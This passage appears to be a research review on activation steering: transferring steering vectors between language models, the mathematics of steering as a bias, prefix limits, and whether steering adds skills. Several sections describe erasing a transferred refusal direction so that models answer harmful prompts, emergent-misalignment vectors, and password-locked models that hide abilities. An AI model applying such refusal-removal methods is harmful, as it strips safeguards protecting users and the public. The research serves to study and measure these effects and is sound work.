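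Chen and colleagues saw a similar split among individual features, which are directions that a separate network learned to pick out from the activations. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning transferred either well or hardly at all. The researchers suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, which a map from a smaller model can't reach. The results of another of their tests fit this explanation. They ran the first part of one model, translated the activations and finished in the other. Going from the 9B model into the 2B model gave a prediction error 8% above the 2B model's own, while going from 2B into 9B gave an error 39% above the 9B model's own.

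### When random directions do as well

A steering vector carried from one model to another can change behaviour a great deal without transferring anything specific. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested this with four models of 1 to 3 billion weights from different families. Syed fine-tuned each on code with security flaws, which can cause bad behaviour on unrelated topics, and counted how many of its 115 replies to non-coding prompts contained code or referred to insecure programming. The count was 4 for every model before fine-tuning and between 43 and 76 afterwards.

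Syed built each model's misalignment vector as a difference of means between its fine-tuned and original versions. Subtracting a model's native vector while it ran removed the unwanted code from 21 to 51 replies. Random and orthogonal directions of the same length changed the count by 2 at most in three of the models. (For Gemma, the outcome depended on which random direction Syed drew.)

Syed fitted ridge maps for all twelve ordered pairs of models. In six pairs, the carried vector cut the number of replies with unwanted code by 13 to 46, but random or orthogonal directions of equal length did about as well. Syed counted an effect as specific only if every control achieved less than half of it, and all six pairs failed this test.

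The most likely explanation is the length of the carried vectors. The six successes were all in Qwen, Llama and Ministral. In those models, random vectors as long as the native vector had done almost nothing, but random vectors as long as the carried ones did a lot, so the carried vectors were probably much longer. Syed used the map's output at its own scale, and scales can differ enormously between model families. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker steered, activations were about 4,000 times as long in Gemma-3-12B as in Llama-3.1-8B. The models had only recently been fine-tuned to write unwanted code, and a long enough vector in almost any direction may disrupt that behavior. Without the random-vector controls, a drop of 46 out of 115 would have looked like a clear success.

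A test of transfer can also be uninformative because the native vector is weak. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal on all 20 ordered pairs of five models, which measured how often steering produced the intended effect at the best strength. Carried vectors scored 71.0%, native vectors 68.0% and a baseline 65.7%, and the carried vectors' advantage was not statistically significant. Since the native vectors barely beat the baseline, there was little effect for the carried vectors to reproduce.

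### The map's training texts

Armstrong and colleagues ran the largest test so far, with both controls and native vectors that clearly worked. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, and tested all 110 ordered pairs. They repeated the main experiments five times with new prompts.

To test steering, they built a refusal vector in each source model using Arditi and colleagues' method, added the carried version to the target, and counted how many of 64 new harmless requests the target refused. They set the strength for each target in advance, using the lowest strength at which the target's own vector made it refuse half of the harmless requests. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful requests before steering, so it could not serve as a target, and the refusal results therefore cover 100 pairs.

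They also carried a correctness direction, which they used to pick the right answer on two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. They used this direction to read the target's activations without changing them. The table gives average recovery in per cent. A negative figure means the answers picked with the carried direction were worse than the target's own.

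| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal, vector added | Refusal, direction erased | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine fields | 54 | 71 | 16 | 77 |
| The same plus unlabelled task prompts | 102 | 82 | 88 | 98 |
| Task prompts alone | 101 | 79 | 87 | 99 |
| Ordinary questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 78 | 73 | 82 |
| 600 maths questions | 2 | 4 | −66 | 15 |
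| *Control: random source direction sent through the general map* | 0 | 2 | −149 | −3 |
| *Control: random direction in the target* | 1 | −1 | −150 | −6 |

For refusal, the task prompts were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, separate from those used to define the vector and those in the test. The regression did not use the harmful and harmless labels. With only 16 of each, recovery averaged 102% across 500 runs. It was at least 80% in 97% of the runs and 44% in the worst.

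In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was steered with a refusal vector from Qwen2.5-7B and asked to name three jobs related to computer programming. It listed three as usual when the vector was transferred with the general map. With a map that had also been fitted on task prompts, the model declined in the same words as it did with its own refusal vector.

Model family and size made little difference to how well refusal vectors transferred once the map included task prompts. A vector from the 1-billion-weight Llama recovered 101% of the native effect in the 70-billion-weight Llama, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%. With the general map, average recovery depended heavily on the target model, ranging from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B.

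The 102% recovery comes from a comparison at one strength per target, so it does not mean that translation improves a vector. Across the whole range of strengths, in one of the five repetitions, recovery was 95%. The lower figures for erasing the direction are explained by the usual method, which erases one direction, found at one layer, from every layer of the model. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map at every layer and erased each layer's own carried direction, recovery rose to 101%.

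An attacker could misuse that result. After the refusal direction was erased, a safety classifier judged 33% to 54% of the replies to harmful prompts unsafe, depending on the map, compared with 6% to 8% by default. But transferring the refusal vector saves an attacker almost no work, because building it directly in the target model from the same 16 prompts of each kind recovered 97%.

The correctness direction is a stronger case for transferring vectors between models. Without labels for which answers were right, Armstrong and colleagues could not build a correctness direction in the target model that helped on ARC at all, while the transferred direction recovered 88% of the gain. It was about as useful as 25 labelled questions.

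### Coverage

The choice of texts matters so much because ridge regression shrinks a steering vector along directions in which the source's activations vary little. Let s be the squared variation of those activations along a direction, summed over all the texts, and let λ be the ridge penalty. If the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, the regression carries the vector's component along that direction at s/(s + λ) of its correct size. This fraction is close to 1 when s is much larger than λ and close to 0 when s is much smaller.

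Suppose the source model has two numbers per activation and the target's activations are identical, so a perfect map would leave every vector unchanged. Suppose also that the texts' variation is 100 along the first number and 0.1 along the second, the penalty λ is 1 and the steering vector is (1, 1). The map multiplies the first component by 100/101, or 0.99, and the second by 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, so the carried vector is about (0.99, 0.09). This turns the vector from 45 degrees to about 5, which rescaling can't correct because it changes only the vector's length.

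Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score c as the length of the vector after this shrinking, divided by its length before. Here that is 0.994/1.414, or about 0.70. Adding texts that vary more along the second number repairs the map quickly:

| Variation along the second number | Carried vector | Coverage | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.99, 0.09) | 0.70 | 40° |
| 1 | (0.99, 0.50) | 0.78 | 18° |
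| 10 | (0.99, 0.91) | 0.95 | 2° |

They also proved a limit on the expected tilt:

sin(tilt) ≤ κ · √(1 − c²)

The factor κ is at least 1 and is larger when the correspondence between the two models shrinks the steering vector compared with other directions. In the example κ is 1, so a coverage of 0.70 allows a tilt of up to about 45 degrees. The proof assumes that the two models correspond linearly on the texts in question.

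In the experiments, recovery rose abruptly with coverage. Refusal runs with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The maths-only map had a coverage of 0.46, the general map 0.88 and the map with task prompts 0.995. Harmful and harmless requests presumably differ in ways that maths questions never do, so maths data gives no information about the direction that separates them.

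Coverage depends on the form of the texts as well as their topic. The general set contained 600 ARC questions, but the general map recovered only 16% of the ARC gain. The correctness direction applies to a question followed by a proposed answer, and the general set contained questions without proposed answers.

Coverage also explains why maps often fail outside the subject they were fitted on. Armstrong and colleagues measured fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when predicting the average would do better. Maps fitted on one subject scored 0.48 on new questions from that subject and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine subjects did nearly as well on each one as the map fitted on that subject alone.

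Coverage is less useful for choosing a source model. With the general map, it was essentially uncorrelated with how well a pair transferred refusal, because it leaves out κ and anything else specific to the pair. Armstrong and colleagues had some success with another check that needs no labels. They replaced the target's activations with the map's predictions and measured how much the target's next-token probabilities changed. Choosing the source with the smallest change raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, while the best possible choice would have given 80%.

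### Do probes transfer better than steering vectors?

Sadeghi and Becker compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, then used them to carry both for truthfulness and sentiment between all six ordered pairs of models, for a total of twelve comparisons. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' performance above chance. The transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect and did worse than the probes in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

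Probes and steering vectors need different translations. A steering vector is a change in activations, so the map from source to target applies to it directly. A probe w gives an activation h the score w·h. To use the source's probe on the target, we map the target's activation back into the source's space and score it there. If M is the matrix of this reverse map, the score is w·(Mh), which equals (Mᵀw)·h, so the right probe for the target is Mᵀw. The two translations are the same for a pure rotation but not in general. When Sadeghi and Becker translated probes into Gemma as if they were steering vectors, the probes lost nearly all of their performance. The correct translation also gave stronger steering in all twelve cases.

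The advantage of probes is probably smaller than it appears from the raw scores. The native probes were almost perfect, and near the ceiling a probe can lose much of its separating power while its score hardly drops. On a scale that corrects for this, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of their separating power and beat the steering vectors in nine of twelve comparisons. By the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive. The comparisons are also not independent, because all twelve come from the same three models.

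The maps are another possible cause. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, which suggests that the text used to fit them included too little of that material. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that part of the loss may come from the maps rather than the models, but nobody has yet repeated their comparison with task texts added. Their steering results are in line with those of Armstrong and colleagues' general map, which recovered 54% of the refusal effect. The same map recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC, and this gap counts against a general rule that reading transfers better than steering.

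Sadeghi and Becker also found that a carried vector can work without resembling the native one, so comparing directions can't replace testing behaviour. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, no better than vectors built from shuffled labels, but they still had about 70% of the native vector's effect. Most of the native vector's length apparently lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, and the carried vectors don't include those directions.

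### Why the results disagree

Syed's carried vectors failed the controls that Armstrong and colleagues' vectors passed, even though both experiments used ridge regression to map between small models from different families. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because carried vectors recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect in the larger experiment's two smallest target models, which have 1 and 1.5 billion weights. Four other differences between the experiments are more plausible explanations.

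**The number of texts and the layer.** Syed used 115 prompts and steered at the last layer, while Armstrong and colleagues used thousands of prompts and mostly steered halfway through the model. When Armstrong and colleagues used 600 mixed questions, their maps had an average R² of 0.27 at mid-depth but only 0.03 at the last layer, which is hardly better than predicting the average. A map fitted on 115 prompts at that layer may therefore have transferred little.

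Armstrong and colleagues scaled the length of every vector to the target model's activations, at a strength where the native vector worked and random directions didn't. Syed's transferred vectors were apparently longer than that range allows, and at those lengths a control can no longer distinguish a good direction from a bad one.

Successfully transferring a vector is stronger evidence in Armstrong and colleagues' test than in Syed's, because they mainly tried to induce a behaviour, while Syed tried to stop one. A disruptive push can stop a behaviour in many ways, but random damage rarely makes a model politely decline to list programming jobs.

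**The vector's origin.** Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, so the models may well have learned similar distinctions. Syed's vectors instead describe changes from a brief fine-tuning that each model went through separately. Those changes might be less alike from model to model, in which case no choice of texts would help.

The first two differences point to weak maps and excessive steering strength, and the last to a real limit on transfer. Telling these explanations apart would take an experiment that transferred Syed's misalignment vectors at mid-depth, with a calibrated strength and a high-coverage map. Until then, Syed's result is best treated as a warning about method, and Armstrong and colleagues' as good evidence of transfer for refusal only. The refusal vector is the only one that steered a model in their test, since they used the correctness and sentiment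 directions only to read activations.

### Activations from both models

Fitting a map on texts requires activations from both models, and adding the carried vector requires write access to the target. Maps between embeddings can be fitted without running texts, but they require part of the target's weights. Someone who has built a refusal vector in an open-weight model therefore can't use any of these methods to carry it into an API-only model, even if the two models are similar inside. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, anyone who has the necessary access could look for the direction in the target itself.

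## What can adding a vector change in a model's computation?

Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations has the same effect as changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds whatever its input. It can shift attention towards some tokens and change when parts of the network switch on, but it doesn't change any weight matrix. Steering is therefore much less flexible than fine-tuning, but no general theorem shows that steering can't give a model a new ability.

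### A steering vector is a bias

Many steps in a language model multiply an activation h by a matrix W and add a constant vector b. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out, adding αv to the result is the same as replacing b with b + αv:

Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

Llama models have no biases of their own, so there b is zero and the steering vector supplies one.

One vector for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B adds up to 131,072 numbers (32 layers × 4,096 dimensions). The model has about 8 billion weights, roughly 61,000 times as many. A single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has almost 17 million entries, 128 times as many as all the vectors together.

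Adding a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas fine-tuning that changes a weight matrix W by ΔW shifts its output by ΔW·h, which depends on the input activation h. For any single input, some vector reproduces that shift exactly. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, call this vector the oracle and define it as the fine-tuned activation minus the original one. But different inputs need different vectors. If fine-tuning moves half of the inputs by +1 along some direction and the other half by −1, the best fixed vector adds zero along that direction.

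Adila and colleagues came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training only 0.04% as many parameters. But their method calculates a new shift from each activation, so this result doesn't show that adding a fixed vector would work as well.

Erasing a direction, as Arditi and colleagues did to stop models from refusing, also does more than change a bias, because the amount removed depends on how much of the direction each activation contains. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows that the same operation can be done as a weight edit, by building it into the matrices that write to the residual stream. The analysis below covers only adding a vector.

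### What attention does with the vector

In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, which the layer computes from the token's activation using the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. The score between token i's query and token j's key determines how much attention i pays to j:

score(i, j) = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j) / √d

where d is the length of a query. The softmax function then turns token i's scores into attention weights A_ij, which are proportional to e^score(i, j) and add up to 1. Token i receives the average of all the values, weighted by A_ij.

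Suppose someone adds v (with the strength already included) at every position. Ignoring normalisation and position encoding, the new score is

[(W_Q h_i)·(W_K h_j) + (W_Q h_i)·(W_K v) + (W_Q v)·(W_K v) + (W_Q v)·(W_K h_j)] / √d

The two middle terms do not depend on j, so they raise or lower all of token i's scores equally. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so these terms cancel. The last term remains, and it acts as a bias on each key:

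b_j = (W_Q v) · (W_K h_j) / √d

Since b_j does not depend on i, it is the same for every query. The steered layer's output is

new output_i = Σ_j A′_ij W_V h_j + W_V v, with A′_ij proportional to A_ij · e^(b_j)

The attention weights sum to 1, so averaging leaves the constant W_V v unchanged. Steering therefore changes the layer in two ways: it multiplies the attention each token receives by a factor, and it adds the same vector to every output.

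*Multi-Head Attention* (2020) gives this expansion for the ordinary biases in an attention layer. In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding results for steering.

For example, suppose one token splits its attention 75% to 25% between "cat" and "mat", and another splits it 25% to 75%. The table shows the attention each gives to "cat" when steering multiplies that word's weight relative to "mat".

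| | Unsteered | × 3 | × 9 | × 1/9 | Preferences swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 75% | 90% | 96% | 25% | 25% |
| Second token | 25% | 50% | 75% | 4% | 75% |

Each token can reach its target in the last column, but no single factor works for both tokens. Changing W_Q or W_K could produce the swap, because the effect depends on the query and the key together.

The derivation is approximate for real models. Normalisation divides each activation by its length, so the same vector affects different tokens differently. Llama's position encoding rotates queries and keys by position, so the terms that cancel above would vary somewhat with the distance between tokens.

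The cancellation also requires steering at every position. If only token j receives the vector, that token's score changes by an amount that depends on the query. *One Token Can Be Enough* proves that, under certain conditions, steering one existing token can have the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. The match is exact for one query and a family of related ones, and the error grows as the query gets further from that family.

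In practice, redirecting attention may matter much less than the constant that the vector adds. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports steering refusal in three models while holding all attention scores at their unsteered values. Steering lost only about 9% of its effect. Most of the effect passed through the values and the feed-forward layers.

Torop and colleagues steered queries and values separately on questions about popular misconceptions. Steering queries, which redirects attention, worked better for multiple choice, and steering values worked better for free answers. They suggest that redirecting attention helps when the prompt already contains the right answer. Redirecting attention can also hurt performance on other tasks. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that steering draws attention away from a small set of tokens those tasks depend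 on, and that the effect grows with steering strength.

### Thresholds

In the simplest design, each unit in a feed-forward layer computes f(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w is the unit's weight vector, b is its bias and f is a nonlinear function. Adding v to h adds w·v to the unit's input, which moves the threshold at which the unit switches on.

A unit could have two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if x + y + b is above zero and 0 otherwise.

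| Inputs | x + y | b = −1.5 (AND) | b = −0.5 (OR) | b = 0.5 (always on) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With b = −1.5, the unit computes AND. Adding the steering vector (0.5, 0.5) raises the sum of its inputs by 1, which turns AND into OR. Doubling the vector keeps the unit on for every input. No steering vector can produce XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The unit would have to switch off when the sum rises from 1 to 2, but raising the sum never switches it off.

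Two units can do more than one. Suppose a network has two identical AND units and outputs the first minus the second, so its output is always 0. Raising the first unit's bias by 1 turns it into an OR unit, and the output becomes OR minus AND, which is XOR.

Whether a steering vector can do this depends on the weights. If both units have weights (1, 1), every vector moves both thresholds equally and the output stays at 0. But suppose the activation has a third coordinate, normally 0, and the units have weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Adding the vector (0, 0, 1) then moves only the first unit's threshold, and the network begins to compute XOR.

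Each feed-forward layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, while a steering vector has 4,096 numbers, so one vector can't set all the thresholds independently. (Llama's units are also more flexible than the ones in this example, because each multiplies two weighted sums together.)

Nonlinear units also allow steering to produce attention patterns in later layers that it could not produce in the first steered layer. Suppose steering raises a unit's input by 1. This switches the unit on for a token whose input was −0.5, but not for one whose input was −5. After the feed-forward layer, the change therefore differs from token to token, and so do the changes to queries and keys in the next attention layer.

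### Formal results on prefixes

The best-known formal limits are for prefixes rather than steering vectors. Prefix-tuning leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains extra vectors placed before the text at every attention layer. A soft prompt adds trained vectors only at the model's input.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, showed that a prefix can't change the relative attention among the tokens of the text within a layer. For a prefix of one vector s,

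new output_i = a_i · W_V s + (1 − a_i) · old output_i

where a_i is the share of token i's attention that goes to the prefix. If a token divided its attention 75% to 25% between "cat" and "mat" and the prefix takes 20%, the split becomes 60% to 20%, still three to one. Steering at every position can change that ratio, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. As *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, the result holds only within one layer, because prefixes in lower layers change the queries and keys of higher ones.

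Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences in small transformers whose training they controlled.

- A one-layer model learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning scored 0%.
- Another one-layer model saw four tasks in training: sorting in either direction, adding one to each digit and adding two. With nothing to tell it which task to do, it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector raised any chosen task to at least 90%.
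- A 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks reached 93% with a prefix on a new combination, sorting and then adding one. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which requires counting.

In a four-layer model, a prefix scored 0% on the counting task, while LoRA, which makes compact changes to weight matrices, reached 92% with the same number of trained parameters. The prefix's failure was therefore not simply due to having too few trainable parameters.

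These experiments fit the view that a prefix can select and combine existing skills but can't add a missing one. Petrov and colleagues said it was unclear how far the limits apply to large models trained on varied data. The 2023 abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but the 2024 revision changed this to "potentially less expressive". In a follow-up, Petrov and colleagues showed that prefixes can approximate any function from one sequence to another if the model has specially chosen weights.

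Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, disputed the practical importance of fixed attention ratios. They found that prefixes substantially change attention patterns in deep language models and still perform badly. They argued that this is because the prefix competes with the text for attention, so a long prefix crowds out the text and a short one has little influence on a long text. When they replaced the prefix with a separate module outside the attention weights, average accuracy across six tests with little training data was 29.4 percentage points higher than with ordinary prefix-tuning and 8.1 points higher than with LoRA. The module contains a trainable matrix and responds to each query, so these results don't show that a fixed vector would do as well.

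Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of limit in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each sequence used a new coin, whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best strategy is to estimate that probability as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). They then tried to adapt the networks to sequences from only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time.

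After seven heads in ten flips, the original strategy predicts heads with a probability of 67%, and after three heads in ten, 33%. In the two-coin world, the correct probabilities are about 80% and 20%. An ordinary prompt works like extra flips at the start. With m extra flips, the gap between the two predictions is 4/(12 + m), or at most 33 percentage points, but the task requires a gap of about 60. So no such prompt can adapt the ideal predictor to the two-coin world.

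In the experiments, soft prompts improved the predictions but still fell short of the best possible, even though they are not real coin flips and so might have escaped this limit. Changing the weights could reach that level. A soft prompt of six vectors was enough for a single coin with a 20% chance of heads. Genewein and colleagues did not test steering vectors.

### Learning with biases alone

*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest argument against a general ceiling. It proves that a network with random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs if the hidden layer is wide enough and only the biases of its units are trained.

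The proof starts from an ordinary network that already approximates the function. A wide enough random layer will almost certainly contain a near-copy of every unit in that network, including its connections to the output. One can then set the biases of those near-copies to the right values and set all the other biases so low that their units never switch on. The XOR network shows on a small scale how changing a bias can make a network compute a function it did not compute before.

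The proof uses enormous widths, and Williams and colleagues treat it as showing only that a solution exists. Their experiments needed far fewer units. They kept one set of random weights in a network with 32,000 hidden units and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image-classification tasks. On most tasks, accuracy was similar to that of fully trained networks of the same size, although full training adjusted about 25 million numbers instead of just the biases.

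Adding a steering vector is more restricted than the method of Williams and colleagues, who could set every unit's bias separately. It is restricted further because the vector is usually a difference of means, which is not optimised for performance on a task. Vectors trained directly on a task, such as those that improved maths scores, are closer to the theorem's conditions.

Hsu and Lai (2026) proved a similar result for soft prompts in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. They showed that one attention layer with random weights can approximate a broad class of functions if it receives the right soft prompt. The layer then behaves like a classical method that predicts by averaging nearby examples. The prompt must contain the information about the function, and a closer approximation needs a longer prompt, larger vectors or a wider network.

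In any network, steering vectors can't add more information than their numbers can store. A full set of vectors for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 numbers, which hold about 262 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so it can't supply a megabyte of random data. But a useful skill may need far less information, so whether steering has a practical ceiling depends on the model, the task and how the vector was made.

### Latent or absent?

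The claim that steering only brings out latent capabilities can be true by definition. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability latent if steering or prompting can elicit it, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Under this definition, steering can never add an absent capability, because any capability it produced would count as latent. For example, adding the vector (0, 0, 1) makes the two-unit network compute XOR, so XOR would count as latent even though the network had never computed it before.

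The claim is testable only if something other than steering shows whether the model already had the ability. Ordinary performance is not enough, because a model with a latent ability can perform as badly before any intervention as a model without it (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*).

A correct answer under steering doesn't show that the model used an existing ability in its usual way. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical change in activations when the prompt demonstrated the task. Vectors of that typical size had little effect.

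They contrast this with an edit that a model does use in its later computation. They trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then changed the models' internal record of that state without changing the visible text. In the two versions of the task, the models applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind.

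Four other tests can provide evidence that doesn't depend on steering.

Asking the unsteered model the same question many times can show whether it already has an ability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An ability that appears 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. More attempts also produce more lucky guesses, so this method works best on problems where guessing almost never gives the right answer. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because the ability might be even rarer or might need a different prompt.

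Few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt, may be enough to reveal a skill the model already has. But the model might also learn the task from the examples, and trained prompts make this problem worse. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) checks for this by training the same kind of prompt, called a prefix, on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The prefix did barely better than always guessing the most common answer, so it had not learned much of the task on its own. This check is necessary because Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts could turn even untrained networks into good predictors of coin flips.

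**Information learned in training.** Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information a model absorbs when it is fine-tuned on the task:

excess description length = Σ (loss on each new example − final test loss)

The loss on each example is measured before the model trains on it. Suppose a model's loss on yes/no questions falls from 1 bit to 0.1 bits. If the loss stays at 1 bit for ten examples and then drops, the total loss above the final level is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits, which suggests that training brought out something already there. If it falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the total is about 450 bits, which suggests that the model had to learn the skill. The measure is not decisive, because a few examples can also teach a simple rule.

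Researchers can also test steering on a model built to hide a skill they know it has. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. If steering restores the skill without the password, it has brought out an ability the model already had. Testing whether steering can also teach a skill requires a comparison model that never learned it, like Petrov and colleagues' model that had only ever sorted in ascending order.

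## Do experiments show a ceiling on the skills steering can bring out?

No experiment has yet shown steering give a model a skill it demonstrably lacked, but few were designed to test this. Steering works best on tasks a model can already partly do. Vectors trained on maths problems can produce most of the improvement that reinforcement learning does, but researchers still disagree about whether that improvement includes any new abilities.

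### Tasks the model can already partly do

Nadaf tested difference-of-means vectors on 12 simple tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each vector was the average activation on prompts with correct worked examples minus the average on prompts without examples. Nadaf then added the vector to the model's activations on new prompts without examples and recorded the accuracy at the best layer and strength.

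In Nadaf's tests of six models on 12 tasks, steering raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. Steered models tended to score highest on the tasks they already did well without steering. The correlation between unsteered and steered accuracy across tasks ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, so unsteered accuracy accounts for roughly half to three quarters of the variation in steered accuracy. Nadaf concluded that the vectors redirect existing capabilities rather than add new ones.

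The vectors also seem to specify a task rather than supply the answers. A single vector, used for every country, made the base version of Llama name the right capital for up to 88% of countries, so the capitals must have come from the model's weights.

Reversing the letters of a word stayed difficult, with an accuracy of 3% to 39%, as Nadaf had predicted. Nadaf had also expected steering to fail at capitalising a word and do badly at naming its first letter. But capitalising reached 41% to 87% in the Llama and Gemma models, though at most 9% in Mistral, and naming the first letter reached 36% to 78% across all six models. Intuition is therefore a poor guide to which skills a model already has.

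The way the vectors are built may explain part of the correlation. A difference of means copies a state that the model enters when it sees worked examples. If the model can't do the task even with examples, there may be no useful state to copy. Nadaf's results are therefore stronger evidence about vectors built from averages than about steering in general.

### Vectors trained on maths problems

A researcher can also train a vector directly for a task. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added a separate vector to the output of each layer. They started the vectors at zero and trained them by reinforcement learning, keeping the model's weights fixed. The model attempted each maths problem several times, and an attempt earned a reward only if it gave the correct answer inside the LaTeX typesetting code for a box. Training made rewarded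 attempts more likely.

They compared this with full fine-tuning and LoRA, two methods that change the weights. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | Before training | Vectors only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 73.84 | 76.49 | 78.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26 | 79.89 | 85.41 | 86.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08 | 70.36 | 74.24 | 76.49 |
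| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.03 | 87.22 | 85.41 | 87.22 |

The results were more mixed on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. With vectors trained on MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51%, above the 44% from full fine-tuning, but Llama-3.1-8B scored only 22%, below the 27% from full fine-tuning.

Sinii and colleagues take these results as support for the view that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has. But this reading depends on their "working assumption" that steering strengthens existing features and never creates new ones, so it assumes the ceiling they say the data support. The vectors could also have produced the same scores by teaching the models something new, which the theory of biases does not rule out.

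### How much of the jump is answer format?

Llama-3.1-8B's score of 1.08% before training is a poor measure of how many problems it could solve. Three of the same untrained models scored much higher on GSM8K in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026), where another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

| Model | Untrained, boxed answer required | Untrained, judged by a language model | Trained vectors, boxed answer required |
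|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63% | 51.9% | 73.84% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26% | 74.0% | 79.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08% | 45.6% | 70.36% |

In this comparison, 64% to 88% of the jump disappears when the untrained models are tested more leniently. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, and because Venhoff and colleagues always took the most likely token while Sinii and colleagues averaged over eight random samples. Still, much of the gain probably came from learning to finish with a boxed answer and to write less erratically.

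The remaining gains, of 6 to 25 percentage points, are harder to explain this way. The same is true of the 21-point gain in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already scored 66% under the strict rule.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that a single vector trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model on six maths benchmarks. Because no layers follow, the vector could only change which tokens the model chose. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

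A single opening word can't teach a model mathematics, so the gain it produces must come from ability the model already had. A vector one layer earlier improved accuracy further, mostly through the feed-forward step of the final layer, so the opening word doesn't explain the whole gain.

### Training without an answer key

Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, again trained only one vector per layer, but without using the correct answers. They had each model attempt a problem many times, treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded the attempts that agreed with it.

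For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the 500 MATH problems used in training rose from 45.9% to 76.7%. With the same vectors and no further training, accuracy on 4,500 other MATH problems rose from 46.3% to 70.9%. The reward contained no outside information about which answers were right. A majority vote among the untrained model's own answers scored 73.4%, so on most problems the correct answer was already the model's most common one. Training mainly taught the model to give that answer at the first attempt.

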